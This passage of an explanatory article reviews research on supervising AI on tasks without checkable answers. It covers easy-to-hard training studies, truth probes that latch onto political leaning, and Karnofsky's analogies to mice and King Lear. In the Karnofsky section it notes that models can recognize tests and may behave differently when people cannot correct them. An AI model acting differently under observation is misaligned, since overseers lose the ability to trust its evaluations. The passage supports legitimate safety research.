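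Training helped mainly on questions close in difficulty to the training questions, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest tenth of questions helped the 14-billion-parameter model with other easy questions but not with those in the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

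Part of the disagreement with the 2024 studies may come from different definitions of "easy". The earlier researchers relied largely on human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little relation to difficulty for models. Questions that people consider easy may therefore include many that are hard for models, so training on them could give a model practice at several levels of difficulty.

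The groups in the newer study were also small. The smallest benchmark had 756 questions, or about 76 per group, and a score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Errors in the answer keys could matter too. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 9% of their GSM8K sample. At that rate, the full set of 1,319 questions would contain about 120 faulty ones, almost enough to fill one of the ten groups. Many of these would probably end up in the hardest group, because models that answer them correctly appear to fail. Scores on that group would then show little of a model's improvement from training on easy questions.

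These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't easily explain why several models and benchmarks showed the same pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can't assume training on easy data will work for much harder tasks. It doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026, or other training methods, would do better.

The study's evidence about prediction is more encouraging. The researchers tested newer Qwen3 models whose results they hadn't used to estimate difficulty. Without further training, these models became steadily less accurate from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. A tester could use such a trend to predict results on hard questions. But the difficulty estimates came from thousands of models' marked answers to the same questions, and nobody can mark answers to questions that have no known answer.

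### The argument over uncheckable tasks

Some AI developers expect that training models on a growing range of checkable tasks will also improve them on uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. Models already write well even though no program can fully define good writing, which supports the view. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognize good writing, so developers can train models directly on human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will improve on tasks where people's judgements are systematically wrong.

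Some tasks in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend, have no known answer. Under one plan, AI agents would do more and more of this research and help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. For instance, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably mark that task, so they might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent could become excellent at predicting them and still design poor experiments. The developers couldn't measure this gap because they have no reliable way to mark the agent's designs.

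Bowkis and colleagues add that even a lot of evidence can be weak if it all depends on the same assumption. Ten papers with the same conclusion, that a model is safe, could all be wrong for the same reason, just as programs in a vote can share a mistake. With no answer key to check the papers against, though, nobody can measure how often this happens.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting truthful answers from a model when people can't supply correct ones. Several of the methods train a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activations to score whether a claim is true. In the easy-to-hard version, the researchers train the probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to harder claims. Another version uses no labels and looks for a score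 that takes opposite values when the answer to "Is this claim true?" is yes and when it is no.

Both approaches can work well on GSM8K's school mathematics under ideal conditions. The researchers then made the conditions more realistic in three ways:

- They used data with a prominent feature unrelated to the question. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up whether a statement leaned left or right instead of whether it was true.
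- They made failures rare in the training data. In one task, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after seeing few or no examples of them.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, or more so.

No method did reliably well on all three. The political example also shows why consistency isn't enough. Answering yes to a partisan claim favours one side and answering no favours the other, so a score for political leaning can change sign between the two answers, exactly as a score for truth should.

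The study used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without written reasoning, and didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. The researchers acknowledge that some of the data was artificial. The study therefore can't show that these methods would fail with the best models of 2026. But the researchers noticed the failures only because they had the correct labels. On a task with no known answers, the same probe could measure the wrong thing with high confidence, and nobody would find out.

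Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He compared tests on limited AI systems to medical research on mice, which can miss effects that occur only in humans. Early systems may be incapable of the behaviour that would make later ones dangerous, so its absence is weak evidence that later ones will be safe. He also compared AI developers to Shakespeare's King Lear, who didn't learn how his daughters would treat him without power until he had given it up. Similarly, a model's behaviour while people can correct it may not show how it would behave when they can't. Models can also recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

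Karnofsky's comparison with mice is more about dangerous behaviour than ordinary mistakes. To find out whether a model adds up invoices correctly, a tester can collect harder invoices and check the model's totals. His argument is strongest when the relevant conditions would be too dangerous to create in a test, or when a mistake would be too serious to correct afterwards.

This matters less for other uncheckable tasks if mistakes eventually become visible. Bowkis and colleagues note that physics has corrected many errors of judgement because later experiments exposed them. A wrong forecast for next year may do little harm if the user keeps a record and learns from it. Advice to the shop is harder to learn from because one branch's sales have many causes, but a chain that opens hundreds of branches could compare those that followed the advice with those that ignored it.

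Another approach is to break a task into parts that people can judge. The shop could check the model's figures for rent, staff costs and nearby competitors separately. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each figure and whether the estimates share a mistake, such as relying on an outdated map of the area. Breaking up the task helps if these judgements are easier than the original one, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open question for alignment research.

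They suggest studying it with tasks that are hard for the people supervising the model but not for everyone. For example, people without medical training could use a model to assess a diagnosis, and doctors could then mark their conclusions. Researchers could also use completed studies that are too recent for the model to have seen. Both designs turn an apparently uncheckable task into a known-answer test, so researchers can see which methods of supervision fail. If a method succeeds, they still have to argue that it will also work on questions that are too hard for the doctors.
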